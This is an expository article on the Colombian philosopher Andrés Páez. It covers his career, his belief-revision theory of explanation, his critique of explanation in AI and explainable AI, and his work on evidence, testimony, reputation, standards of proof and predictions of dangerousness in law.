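# The work of Andrés Páez, philosopher of explanation at the Universidad de los Andes

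## Education, posts and fields of research

Andrés Páez is a Colombian philosopher and professor at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá who works on explanation, evidence and artificial intelligence. He trained in the philosophy of science, which examines how scientists reason and what their theories, models and explanations achieve. Much of his writing is in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and a large part of it is in legal epistemology, which studies how courts can know or justifiably accept facts and how strong the evidence must be.

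Páez wrote his dissertation on what an explanation has to be, a question philosophers of science had argued about since the 1940s. AI researchers read him because they now face the same question. Many machine-learning systems, especially deep neural networks, turn an input into an output in a way that people cannot readily follow. A doctor or a parole officer who has to act on the output may want an explanation of it, and research on how to supply one is called explainable AI, or XAI. Páez brought his question to machine learning in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which argues that the field should first settle what it is for a person to understand a model. Technical papers cite the article, including *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), on the use of decision theory to evaluate explanations. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) cites both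 the article and a chapter he published in 2026.

### Training and posts

Páez took a five-year B.A. in philosophy at Los Andes and graduated in March 1993. In those years he also worked as an editorial assistant at the university's genetics institute, then as a translator and copy editor for the publisher Tercer Mundo and as a production editor at the university's press.

Two Colombian institutions paid for most of Páez's studies in the United States. The Colfuturo Foundation gave him a full scholarship for two years (1994–1996), and Colciencias, the state institute for the advancement of science, gave him another for four years (1996–2000). He enrolled at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, which also gave him fellowships, the last of them a Helaine Newstead fellowship for the dissertation year 2000–2001. From 1996 he also taught at the university's colleges, mainly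 introductory philosophy and logic at Queens College.

Páez received his master's degree in February 2001, with a thesis on the origins of David Hume's theory of space, and his doctorate in February 2002. Arnold Koslow advised both the thesis and the dissertation, and Jonathan Adler, Alberto Cordero, Michael Levin and Rohit Parikh sat on the dissertation committee. The dissertation, *Explanations in K. An Analysis of Explanation as a Belief Revision Operation*, treats explanation as a change in what an inquirer believes. The German publisher Athena published it as a book in 2006.

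He returned home at once. In 2002 he was an adjunct professor at the Universidad Nacional and then became assistant professor at Los Andes, where he was promoted to associate professor with tenure in 2008. He held that rank until 2023 and is now full professor. His profile on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, gives the new title, but the university's website still lists him as *profesor asociado*. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Páez 2019) lists three visiting professorships: at the law school of the Universitat de Girona in Spain (spring 2011), in the graduate programme in philosophy of science at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (autumn 2014), and in the philosophy department of the University of California, Irvine (autumn 2015).

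Páez has taught courses on Descartes, Kant and the scientific revolution, and seminars on induction, causation, the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, and evidence and truth in law. He also wrote a Spanish logic textbook, *Introducción a la lógica moderna* (2007, second edition 2010). Some of his students have become his co-authors. Migdalia Arcila-Valenzuela, whose master's thesis on epistemic injustice he was supervising in 2019, wrote with him on the same subject in 2022 and 2023. Sebastián Murgueitio Ramírez, who wrote an undergraduate thesis on causation under him in 2013, co-wrote a paper with him on causation and the conservation of energy in general relativity.

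### Groups, offices and conferences

Since 2002 Páez has directed Philogica, a research group in logic, epistemology and philosophy of science whose members are professors and students from Los Andes and the Universidad del Rosario. Its stated aim is to encourage analytic philosophy (the tradition that relies on logic and close argument) in Colombia. The group holds a national congress about every two years. The first was in Bogotá in November 2009. The fifth, in Villa de Leyva in May 2018, was held jointly with the conference of the Latin American Association for Analytic Philosophy. Páez was president of that association from 2016 to 2018, after two years on its governing board and two as vice-president.

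In 2020 Páez founded the Red Latinoamericana de Epistemología Jurídica, a network of Latin American scholars who study how courts determine facts, and he still coordinates it. Its members come from law, philosophy, psychology and forensic science, and one of its declared purposes is to build a *cultura probatoria* in the region, a culture of taking proof seriously. Latin American meetings on legal epistemology began before the network had a name, first in Bogotá in June 2013 and then in Lima, Mexico City and Santiago de Chile, and Páez spoke at each.

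His offices in AI are all recent. He is a researcher at CINFONIA, the university's centre for research and training in artificial intelligence, which Pablo Arbeláez leads and which describes itself as the first academic AI centre in Latin America. The university's governing council approved its creation in 2020. Páez has served on the scientific committee of all four World XAI conferences, and since 2024 on the editorial board of *Minds and Machines*, the journal that printed his 2019 article. (His older editorial posts are at *Ideas y Valores*, a Colombian philosophy journal, from 2004, and at *Quaestio Facti*, a journal on reasoning about legal evidence.)

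Páez co-chaired the programme of the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society in Madrid in October 2025 with Emanuelle Burton and Nicholas Mattei, and the three also edited its *Proceedings* (2025). According to the programme of AIES (2025), they sent 748 papers out for review and accepted 238, up from 468 reviewed and 150 accepted the year before. He came to this large, mostly technical field indirectly, after a dissertation on explanation and belief revision.

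### The phases of the research

The 2019 CV traces that route through dated publications, talks and grants. Páez's early work is mainly about explanation, but he also wrote articles on euthanasia, on Hume and Pierre Bayle, and on the philosopher Arthur Danto's criterion for what counts as art. A grant for "A Pragmatist Account of Causation and Explanation" ran from 2004 to 2006, and he published papers on scientific explanation in 2004, 2006 and 2008. This phase ends with *Artificial explanations* (Páez, 2009), which criticizes the notion of explanation then current in AI, where researchers worked with systems of explicit logical rules.

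For the next ten years Páez lists no publication on AI, and no talk whose title mentions it. He worked mainly on evidence. In 2009 and 2010 he gave talks on when a fact counts as scientific evidence for a hypothesis. By November 2010 he was asking what evidence-based medicine can teach about evidence in general, and in December he gave a talk on standards of scientific proof at the Girona law school. He returned there as visiting professor a few months later and spoke on testimony. A second Colciencias grant, "Thresholds of Scientific Evidence", covered 2011 to 2013. He seems to have come to legal questions through a problem in the philosophy of science. He went on to publish articles on testimony, reputation and expert prediction, and coordinated *Hechos, evidencia y estándares de prueba* (2015), a volume of essays on facts, evidence and standards of proof. Of the three referees he named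 in 2019, one was Koslow, and the other two, Larry Laudan and Susan Haack, were philosophers of science or logic who by then had law school addresses.

He did not drop explanation entirely in these years. He published on causes that lower the probability of their effects in 2013, and his chapter "Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision" came out in 2018. But he had given a talk under that title in Amsterdam in August 2005, so the chapter is better evidence of what he thought in the first phase than of a return to the subject.

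Páez returned to the subject of explanation in February 2019 with a talk to his own department on the concept of explanation in AI, "¡Siri, no te entiendo!" ("Siri, I don't understand you!"). In April he spoke at the law faculty on AI and the right to an explanation, and he repeated the February talk in Buenos Aires and twice in Santiago that August. His article in *Minds and Machines* appeared online the same year. His CV of September 2019 already lists explainable AI among his specialities.

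Since then he has continued both lines of research. PhilPeople's *Department Members*, a list of recent work by the philosophers at Los Andes, includes his work from 2022 and 2023 on injustice in the treatment of witnesses. For 2024 it lists a study with Natalia Ramírez-Bustamante of algorithmic discrimination in hiring, which combines the two lines, and a manifesto on the open problems of XAI with eighteen co-authors, which won the journal *Information Fusion*'s best-paper award for 2025. *Hacia una inteligencia artificial centrada en los seres humanos* (Páez, Gutiérrez and Acosta-Navas, 2025) introduces a journal issue on what the social sciences can contribute to AI, and *El legado de Larry Laudan y el futuro de la epistemología jurídica* (Amaya and Páez, 2025) pays tribute to Laudan.

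### Scientific explanation in Hempel's scheme

All of this work on explanation starts from, and mostly against, one account of it. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher who worked in the United States, proposed that to explain an event is to derive a statement of it from general laws together with the particular conditions of the case:

> L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (general laws)
>
> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
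>
> therefore E (the event happened)

A water pipe bursts overnight in an unheated cabin. The relevant laws are that water expands when it freezes and that a closed vessel breaks when the pressure inside exceeds what its walls can bear. The conditions are that the pipe was full and shut at both ends, the night was cold enough for long enough to freeze the water, and the metal could not withstand the resulting pressure. Given these laws and conditions, the pipe had to burst. Someone who had known them the evening before could have predicted it, which fits Hempel's view that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected.

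The statement that the pipe burst is the *explanandum*, what is to be explained. The laws and conditions together are the *explanans*, the statements that explain it. A valid derivation is not enough. "Someone struck the pipe with a sledgehammer", joined to a suitable law about metal and sledgehammers, also entails that the pipe broke, but explains nothing if nobody struck it. Hempel therefore required that the explanandum and the explanans both be true, a condition called *factivity*. Páez gives the usual argument for it, which is that without factivity one would have to accept that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy provided genuine scientific explanations, and so did the chemistry of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that was supposed to escape from burning things. His later problem with XAI also starts from this condition, because he holds that for many opaque models nobody can meet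 it.

Often only a statistical law is available, and for these cases Hempel had a second scheme, in which the explanans makes the explanandum highly probable without entailing it. In *Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision* (2018), Páez discusses a difficulty with this scheme. Adding a true premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid, but adding one to a probabilistic argument can reverse its conclusion. Suppose that nine in ten full pipes burst in a frost this hard. That seems to explain why a particular pipe burst, until one learns that it was wrapped in foam and that only one in twenty wrapped pipes bursts. Both figures may be true, but they support opposite conclusions because they belong to different reference classes, the groups of cases in which one counts.

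Hempel's answer was to use the narrowest reference class to which the case belongs, as far as present knowledge goes. The qualification about present knowledge is a large concession, because someone may later discover that the class divides further (into old foam and new foam, say), and the explanation may then fail although nothing about the pipe has changed. Hempel accepted this, and wrote that a statistical explanation of a particular event is relative to a "knowledge situation", which he represented by a set K of accepted sentences. He later gave up the demand for high probability, under criticism from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

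He went no further than that. He regarded what a particular person wants to know or finds enlightening as pragmatic, a matter for psychology, and held that explanation as such needs no reference to individual questioners "any more than does the concept of mathematical proof". Factivity fits this view well, since a statement is true or false regardless of who believes it. The set K, whose letter Páez put in the title of his dissertation, fits it less well, because it contains what people accept at a given time, and some of that may be wrong.

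## Explanation as a change of belief, and the first critique of AI

Páez kept Hempel's set K but abandoned Hempel's aim of leaving the inquirer out of the account. In *Explanations in K*, Páez (2006) argues that even an accurate statement of why something happened becomes a genuine explanation only if some person or group can see value in it for their inquiries. The 2018 chapter sets out the theory in twenty pages.

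Páez takes his tools from belief revision, the formal study of how a body of beliefs should change when someone adds or withdraws information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Isaac Levi posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s and provided much of its formal framework. A set of sentences, K, stands for a person's beliefs and contains everything that follows logically from them. Nobody draws all those consequences, so Levi reads K as what a person is committed to believing. Expansion adds a sentence to K and removes nothing, contraction removes one, and revision adds one and removes whatever would contradict it. For Páez, explaining is a kind of expansion. The sentence P, "the pipe burst", is already in K, and the inquirer adds information that connects it with the rest of K.

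Levi took from Charles Sanders Peirce the view that inquirers treat whatever they fully believe as true and settled until they find good reason to doubt it. People's judgments of truth depend on K, although truth itself does not. In Páez's theory, inquirers can therefore apply factivity only by asking whether an explanation is true as far as they can now judge. He also separates understanding from certainty. How well someone understands P depends on how well P fits with their other beliefs, and a person can be quite sure of a fact but hardly understand it.

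Acquiring a belief takes effort and may introduce an error, so inquirers need an incentive to take that risk, and understanding is one of the strongest. But an explanation that doesn't serve their purposes is not worth the risk, and one that explains too much "might be too good to be true".

Hempel would have called much of this pragmatic and left it to psychology. Páez replies with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Michael Friedman, who accused Hempel in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) of equivocating on the word "pragmatic". It can mean psychological, having to do with people's thoughts, beliefs and attitudes, or subjective, varying from one individual to the next. Rational belief is pragmatic only in the psychological sense, because evidence that makes it rational for one person to believe a sentence makes it rational for anyone. Friedman saw no reason why scientific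 understanding could not be objective in the same way. Páez agrees with Hempel that explanation must not depend on personal quirks, but he sees no reason to avoid mentioning what a scientific community believes and wants to know.

Friedman's analogy shows only that such a notion is possible. Páez tries to construct one, for single events in well-defined scientific settings, and defends three theses:

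1. Whether some information is a potential explanation of P is mostly a non-pragmatic matter.
2. Some of the potential explanations of P have an epistemic value (a value for the purposes of inquiry) that people can determine objectively.
3. Someone who wants to understand P should accept only potential explanations whose objective value is positive.

### Potential explanations

The K in these theses belongs to a community of experts. It is the strongest body of belief that follows from each expert's beliefs, so it contains only what they all agree on. Besides facts, it includes their shared views about which problems matter, which experiments are reliable and how to reason.

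In Páez's definition, a potential explanation E contains exactly two sentences. One states a fact, Q. The other states that Q makes a difference to the probability of P:

> p(P | Q) > p(P | not-Q), or p(P | Q) < p(P | not-Q)

The first formula means that P is more probable if Q is true than if it is false. The second admits obstacles, because part of understanding why a pipe burst is knowing what could have prevented it and did not. E must also meet these conditions:

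- E is consistent with K.
- K does not already contain the whole of E.
- Q is not "screened off" by anything in K: there is no accepted fact R such that, once R is given, Q makes no further difference to the probability of P.
- P and Q are logically independent, so that P cannot explain itself.

The condition about R rules out spurious correlations. For example, ice on the cabin windows makes a burst pipe more probable, but not for experts who already know how cold the night was.

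The definition contains no probability values. Páez thinks they help people predict and weigh evidence, but not explain. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had required explanations to give exact probabilities, for a reference class that no further relevant fact could divide. Paul Humphreys, another philosopher of science, objected that the exact probability of a heavy smoker's death from lung cancer would have to take into account cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri and a smoke-filled room the man once entered briefly. Humphreys therefore asked only for causes that raise or lower the chance of the event.

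Páez follows him in this but finds that a similar problem remains. A cause that seems to raise the chance of an effect may turn out to lower it once an unknown factor is taken into account, and nobody can be certain that no such factor exists. He argues that if an explanation had to hold up against every unknown factor, science would never have produced one. His condition therefore mentions only facts R that are already in K, and the first thesis includes the word "mostly". This has the same drawback as Hempel's account of statistical explanation, since a discovery about R can disqualify an explanation that experts had good reason to accept.

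### The acceptance rule

Many outlandish stories meet these conditions, so experts need a way to choose. Páez has them weigh credibility against content. The credibility of E, C(E), is a weighted average of the probabilities that the individual experts give it. For content he uses Levi's measure M, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as a sentence rules out more possibilities. The sentence's content is 1 − M. Although M obeys the laws of probability, Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, insists that it does not measure how strongly anyone believes the sentence.

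Content is only a minimum standard of explanatory value, and Páez looks for a better one but does not find it. Friedman and Philip Kitcher measured an explanation by how far it unifies our knowledge, but their accounts suit laws better than single events. D. H. Mellor held that a cause explains better the more it raises the chance of its effect. Páez follows Richard Jeffrey in replying that, in a truly random process, the information that explains an outcome would also have explained its absence, whatever the odds. William Whewell's "consilience", the number of facts a hypothesis accounts for, also suits laws better than single events, and a theory can explain too much, as Lavoisier complained of phlogiston. Experts may add any other criterion they agree on. If they cannot agree how to rank an explanation, they leave it out of the calculation, so the second thesis covers only some explanations.

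The total value is a weighted sum, αC(E) + (1 − α)(1 − M(E)). The weight α is at least 0.5, because the wish for content should not outweigh the wish to avoid error, and less than 1, because content should count for something. Dividing by α and dropping a constant gives a simpler formula that ranks explanations in the same order:

> V(E) = C(E) − qM(E), where q = (1 − α)/α

The number q, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the experts' boldness, also taken as an average. The experts accept E if V(E) is positive, reject it if V(E) is negative, and remain uncommitted if V(E) is zero.

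In an invented example, investigators consider three explanations of a burst pipe. The safe one is that the pipe was corroded, the bold one is that a particular valve jammed on the first night of the frost, and the poor one is that somebody hit the pipe.

| Explanation | C | M | V if q = 0.5 | V if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion (safe) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jammed valve (bold) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
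| A blow (poor) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

The safe explanation scores twice as high as the bold one at q = 0.5. They tie at q = 1, because the investigators care enough about content to make up for the valve story's doubtful credibility.

More cautious experts use a lower q, which raises every score and so lets more explanations through. They still commit themselves to less, because Páez defines *the* objective explanation of P as the disjunction of all the explanations with positive scores, and a disjunction gets weaker as explanations are added. Here the disjunction is "corrosion or a jammed valve", so the investigators do not have to believe the valve explanation by itself, which they think is more likely false than true.

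The disjunction is also a problem because Levi designed his rule for a list of answers exactly one of which is true. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives the example of a liquid that will turn red, white or blue. With such a list, the score of a disjunction is the sum of the scores of its parts, so the inquirer does best to keep every answer that scores above zero. But more than one explanation can be true, as when a corroded pipe also has a jammed valve. The scores then cannot simply be added, and experts who follow the rule may settle for "one or the other" when their evidence favours "both". Olsson also doubts that a disjunction counts as an answer, since "red or white" will not satisfy somebody who asks what colour the liquid will turn. He is criticizing Levi, but the point seems to me at least as damaging for explanations, because the owner of the cabin will still want to know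 which it was.

### Levi's disagreement and the averaging of experts

Levi disagreed with this use of his framework, for reasons Páez reports in a footnote. Levi held that every explanation with probabilistic premises presupposes a deductive one, of Hempel's first kind, stated in terms of dispositions. He also connected statistical explanation with removing surprise. Persson (2006), in *Levi on the Reality of Dispositions*, describes Levi's example of a coin. Some coins can land on edge, so the fact that a coin was tossed does not explain why it landed heads or tails. To fill the gap, one says that this coin has a "surefire disposition" to land heads or tails when tossed, and a law then covers the case. For Levi, the disposition is a stopgap that scientists must later fit into a proper theory.

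By that standard, "corrosion makes a burst more probable" is not yet an explanation, because the law behind it is missing. Páez answers only that his account does not have the consequences Levi wanted, which does not resolve the dispute about laws. He does give a substantive argument about surprise in the 2009 paper.

Levi and Páez also differ over how to handle disagreement. Levi allows an inquirer who is torn between several standards of value to average them if the average seems a satisfactory resolution. Otherwise, he thinks the inquirer should stay in doubt and keep all the standards, and he treats unsettled probabilities in a similar way. Páez's experts can also agree to disagree about the value of some explanations, but they need a single probability for each explanation, which they get by averaging. If five experts give an explanation a probability of 0.9 and five give it 0.1, the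 equally weighted average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had given it 0.5. Someone must also choose the weights. Averaging protects the verdict from any one expert's preferences, but it doesn't ensure that the group is right.

At the end of the chapter, Páez takes up a related worry. If someone already accepts an explanation, she understands no more after the community examines it and rates it as highly as possible, so it is unclear why she should ask for its judgment. Páez answers partly that most new hypotheses fail when other people examine them, so it would be rash to believe one fully before they have, although she may explore what would follow if it were true. He also says that objectivity is a property of information that some people value and others do not, and that people who join a scientific community do value it. In his view, subjective understanding is not inferior, and a theory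 of scientific explanation leaves it out only because scientists want something else.

This explains why scientists seek agreement, but does less to show that agreement leads to truth. Only the prudential part bears on truth, and it depends on colleagues trying to find fault with a hypothesis, which is different from averaging their opinions.

### The critique of explanation in AI

Meanwhile, AI researchers had also built theories of explanation on belief revision. Páez begins his 2009 article by complaining that they use epistemological notions "in a fast and loose manner", though he grants that this seldom does practical harm. He is concerned with systems that reason with explicit logical sentences. In the usual definition, E explains P relative to K if K and E are consistent and together entail P. For example, when a user asks a database program to insert P, the program looks for some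 E, consistent with the stored facts, from which P would follow, and E then supports the insertion. "Explanation" thus came to mean anything that supports adding a new belief.

The most detailed theory of this kind was in Maurice Pagnucco's dissertation (Sydney, 1996). Pagnucco proposed that an agent who receives new information should first look for an explanation of it and then add both to its beliefs. The idea has some psychological support. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) cites studies in which people given conflicting information try to explain the conflict rather than change their beliefs as little as possible, as in the standard models.

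Páez objects that this reverses the order of explanation. People ask why P happened when they already believe that it did, whereas Pagnucco's agent needs E in order to accept P. Some researchers knew they were departing from ordinary usage. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, require an explanation to be enough to induce belief in an observation, or at least to make it consistent with other beliefs. Páez credits them with saying openly that their "observation" is something the agent has yet to accept.

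The support is also weak. The agent adds E only because E would account for P, so it justifies one new belief with another that has no independent justification. Pagnucco admits that it may be impossible to tell afterwards which E the agent used. Páez asks how an agent can have relied on a reason that it has to reconstruct later.

Páez's clearest counterexample to Pagnucco comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long when the sun is at 45 degrees. Anyone who knows some geometry can infer that the pole is 10 metres tall. The shadow and the angle satisfy Pagnucco's definition and justify the belief about the height, but they do not explain why the pole is that tall.

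Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of modern belief revision, avoided the first mistake because his explanations start from a fact P that the agent already believes. The central test in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (Gärdenfors 1980) is that an explanation should non-trivially increase the "belief value" of what it explains. In the 1988 version that Páez discusses, the agent imagines not believing P, by contracting K, and asks how surprising P would then be. E explains P if it would make P less surprising and the agent does not already accept E. The more E reduces the surprise, the better the explanation.

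Páez answers with two stories. In the first, an old sailor had watched the moon and the tides for so many years that he was practically certain the tide would rise at noon. Newton's law of gravitation could hardly make him more certain, but it helped him understand why the tide rose. In the second, a tourist in the Sahara who believes that it never rains there sees a storm coming. If someone had told her that the barometer was falling and that a storm always follows a falling barometer, she would have expected the storm. She would not have been surprised, but she would still have been puzzled, because a falling barometer does not explain a storm.

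In 1974, Friedman had already used the barometer against Hempel's claim that an explanation shows the event was to be expected. He showed that having grounds to expect something is different from understanding it. The examples of the sailor and the tourist show that the objections to Hempel also apply to Gärdenfors's weaker demand that an explanation reduce surprise, although Gärdenfors thought it escaped them. Páez adds that there is often no surprise to reduce. Most people, for example, have no degree of belief about whether it rained in the Azores today. Levi, whose definition of surprise Páez uses here, agreed with this conclusion.

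Páez argues that both theories confuse explanation with the justification of belief. He traces the confusion to a 1948 article by Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who treated explanation and prediction as logically symmetrical.

His own conditions handle the barometer better than the flagpole. If the experts already know that the air pressure fell, that fact screens off the barometer. But probabilistic relevance is symmetric. If the height of the pole makes a certain shadow more probable, the shadow also makes that height more probable, and it counts as a potential explanation of the height unless K contains a fact that screens it off. The experts could include in K a principle that effects do not explain their causes, but that principle would exclude the shadow on grounds other than probability.

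### Five desiderata

Páez ends the 2009 article with five things he would want from an AI theory of explanation:

1. It should model finite agents with limited time, memory and deductive ability, and distinguish what they explicitly believe from what their beliefs merely imply.
2. It should allow cases in which the agent already accepts both the explanandum and the explanans.
3. It should tolerate inconsistent theories and isolate the contradictions, since real scientific theories contain anomalies.
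4. It should accommodate different ways of searching for a hypothesis and not depend on a single theory of explanation.
5. It should be able to express causal, functional, intentional and probabilistic statements, and to distinguish particular facts from general laws.

Páez doubted that any model could satisfy all five at once, and his own does not, since it requires consistency with K and all its explanations are probabilistic. The second item is harder to reconcile with his model. Páez defends it with cases from the history of science in which people already held the theory that explained a fact but had not worked out the difficult derivation. He also criticizes Gärdenfors's account because it makes an explanation lose its power as soon as the agent accepts it. Yet the 2018 chapter requires that K not already contain the whole of E. One can reply that this requirement concerns candidates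 for acceptance, and that a candidate can still explain after the experts have accepted it. The reply does not help with an explanation that was in K all along without anyone noticing.

The second item rests on what Páez calls the first challenge for such a model, which is to restore factivity. The agent should start from a fact it already believes, and a genuine explanation of that fact must be true. Páez set this requirement for systems whose beliefs were sentences a person could read and check. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, he later concluded that explanations in this traditional sense are impossible to find for opaque models.

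## Evidence, testimony and bias in the courtroom

Between the 2009 and 2019 articles, Páez turned mostly to the question of when a court is justified in accepting a fact it did not witness. For example, a judge deciding whether a driver ran a red light must rely on a bystander's testimony, perhaps an engineer's report, and testimony about the bystander's honesty. Páez asks how good a reason for belief each kind of evidence provides, and compares the answer with the assumptions behind the rules of evidence, mainly those of the United States and Colombia.

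### Testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether people may take someone's word by default. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, and that these reasons must ultimately come from perception, memory and induction, not from more testimony. Anti-reductionists, who follow Hume's critic Thomas Reid, regard testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like eyesight, and hold that people may trust it unless they have a reason to doubt it. In *La prueba testimonial y la epistemología del testimonio*, Páez (2014) asks which view the law takes.

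The law appears reductionist, in that it demands reasons for trusting testimony that do not themselves depend on testimony, but this demand fails in practice. Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness testify only if there is enough evidence that the witness has personal knowledge of the matter, and Colombia's code of criminal procedure has a similar requirement. But a lawyer who wants to show that an eyewitness has poor eyesight calls an expert, whose knowledge comes largely from teachers and researchers the judge will never meet. Páez borrows the philosopher John Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom will never know how the other teams reached their results. The judge similarly relies on a chain of testimony that nobody can check in full.

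He also rejects the philosopher of science Peter Lipton's proposal that a hearer should believe a statement only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it. His objection, similar to one he made to AI researchers in 2009, is that explaining is not the same as justifying. A full explanation of the bystander's statement would include why he chose those words and whom he wanted to understand them, most of which the judge cannot check. She wants to know whether he stood where he could see the light. Lipton could reply that she asks this because the answer affects whether the statement's truth is part of the best explanation of why he made it. Páez acknowledges that Lipton would not accept the distinction between explanation and justification, but does not argue the point further.

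His own answer develops Elizabeth Fricker's idea that testimony is not a single category and that hearers should decide case by case how wary to be. Páez applies this to the individual statements within a single witness's testimony. If the bystander says that he was born in Lima, and his birthplace has no bearing on the case, the court simply accepts it, but what he says about the light needs more scrutiny. Páez ranks statements by their "informational value", which combines relevance (how much the statement changes the probability of a hypothesis), explanatory power and probative force. The more valuable a statement, the higher the standard of credibility the court should apply to it.

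This is a sensible use of a court's limited time, but it creates a problem in many rape trials, where the complainant's account is almost the only evidence about consent. Because that account has such high informational value, she would have to meet the most demanding standard of any witness, and this is the sort of case where prejudice about who is believable can do the most harm.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of a prejudice about their identity. In *The Evidential Problems of Testimonial Injustice in Law* (2023), Páez and Arcila-Valenzuela argue that nobody can establish that this happened in a particular trial, because the necessary conditions are impossible to verify and depend on psychological assumptions that researchers have since discredited. They propose treating it as a recurrent pattern instead. Such a pattern can be a reason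 to reform the rules, but it does little to help a witness who thinks a particular judge disbelieved her unfairly.

### Reputation

US rules generally forbid lawyers to use a person's character to prove what that person did on a particular occasion, but they allow many exceptions, as Cardiff University's *Legal Character Evidence Prohibitions and the Opacity of Character* points out. One exception lets lawyers use testimony about a witness's reputation to support or attack the witness's credibility.

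In *Reputation and Group Dispositions* (2018), Páez distinguishes having a reputation from deserving it. Someone has a reputation in a group if information about them has spread among the members in a certain way and most members are disposed to interpret and evaluate them in light of it. Those members then expect certain behaviour from the person and tend to look for evidence that fits.

Suppose a shopkeeper testifies that everybody in the village knows the bystander to be a liar. According to Dunham's *Reputation Evidence in the Age of Instagram* (2021), courts traditionally considered such evidence reliable because they had in mind a community whose members casually observed one another over a long period. Dunham worries that this no longer holds on social media, where people share curated versions of themselves. If Páez is right, the evidence is already a problem in the village, because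 forty neighbours who all heard the same story and have seen the man in its light ever since are not forty independent observers. By 2021 Páez had concluded that courts should stop using reputation to support or undermine credibility, since the evidence is extremely weak and better substitutes often exist. Some neighbours may have judged the man from their own dealings with him, but then those dealings are the evidence, and his reputation adds little.

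### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court accepts a claim. In *La negligencia institucional frente al riesgo epistémico de los sesgos cognitivos*, Páez (2025) follows Larry Laudan in holding that evidence alone cannot determine how strict the standard should be. Under a stricter standard, courts convict fewer innocent people and acquit more guilty ones, and the acceptable ratio between these errors depends on a society's values. Laudan came to law from the same tradition as Páez, and Rachel Laudan recalls in *Quaestio facti* (2026) that he began his doctoral thesis at Princeton with a committee that included Hempel.

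Páez also examines the lower threshold for admitting evidence. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is close to his own test for potential explanations. Páez argues, against Laudan's all-or-nothing view, that legal relevance comes in degrees and that a court should not admit evidence whose effect is negligible. He defends minimum thresholds at greater length in his own chapter on standards of proof in medicine and law in *Hechos, evidencia y estándares de prueba*.

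The difficulty with a threshold is that weak evidence accumulates. Ten independent facts, each 1.3 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent, together multiply the odds of guilt by almost 14. A court that excluded each fact as too weak would discard a substantial case, so a threshold would have to take the other evidence into account.

### Predictions of dangerousness

When judges and parole boards ask whether a person will be violent if released, experts answer using either clinical judgment or actuarial instruments, which estimate risk from statistics about groups of people. In *The Prediction of Future Behavior*, Páez (2016) calls both kinds of testimony scientifically baseless.

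His main example is the Adam Walsh Act, a 2006 US federal statute. It allows the Bureau of Prisons to hold an inmate past his release date if the government proves by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, that he is sexually dangerous. The inmate need not have a record of sex offences. He must have a serious mental illness, abnormality or disorder that would make it hard for him to refrain from such acts, but the statute defines none of these terms. Of the people committed under such laws, 85% have a diagnosis of paraphilia, a category of abnormal sexual behaviour that included homosexuality until 1973.

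Even with a clear diagnosis, reoffending is hard to predict because it is fairly rare. The studies Páez cites put the rate for sexual crimes at 10 to 15% after five years and 20% after ten. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, and that an expert correctly classifies 80% of those who will and 80% of those who will not. The expert identifies 120 of the 150 reoffenders, but also labels 170 of the other 850 prisoners dangerous. The court might then detain 290 people, about 59% of whom would not have committed another crime.

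Real clinicians may do worse than this. In a 1979 study by Quinsey and Ambtman, four senior forensic psychiatrists and nine teachers used the same data to predict the behaviour of 30 people released from prison, and the teachers were more accurate. The study was small, but Páez cites other studies in which clinicians grew more confident with experience without becoming more accurate.

Páez argues that actuarial methods are likely to make judicial policy an artifact of the instrument instead of a sound political and moral decision. Slobogin, in *Dangerousness and Expertise Redux*, would bar the government from presenting clinical predictions as part of its main case, because the other side can hardly test them, but would allow actuarial ones, because empirical evidence suggests that courts give them appropriate weight. The defence could use both in reply. Slobogin also reports that judges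 and juries are strongly inclined to find people dangerous. This is a problem for Páez's stricter position, because a judge who hears no expert still has to make a prediction, and may make a more alarmist one.

### Judges' cognitive biases

Páez also studied cognitive biases in judges. According to his CV, he spoke on the subject at the Supreme Court of Peru in September 2017. He later wrote a chapter on it for *Razonamiento jurídico y ciencias cognitivas* (Arena, Luque and Moreno Cruz, 2021). He defines a cognitive bias as a systematic, involuntary and unconscious departure from a standard of rationality. He distinguishes these biases from racism, sexism and other social prejudices, which have cultural origins and less predictable effects.

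Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable than it was. In 1931 a New Jersey court held the executors of a will liable for not foreseeing the stock market crash of 1929. Another bias leads people to judge by resemblance and ignore how common a feature is. Experts in child abuse cases often testify that a child's behaviour "is consistent with" that of abused children. To know what this is worth, a court needs the likelihood ratio, where E is the behaviour and H the hypothesis of abuse:

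> p(E | H) / p(E | not-H)

If children who have not suffered abuse behave this way just as often, the ratio is 1 and the testimony proves nothing.

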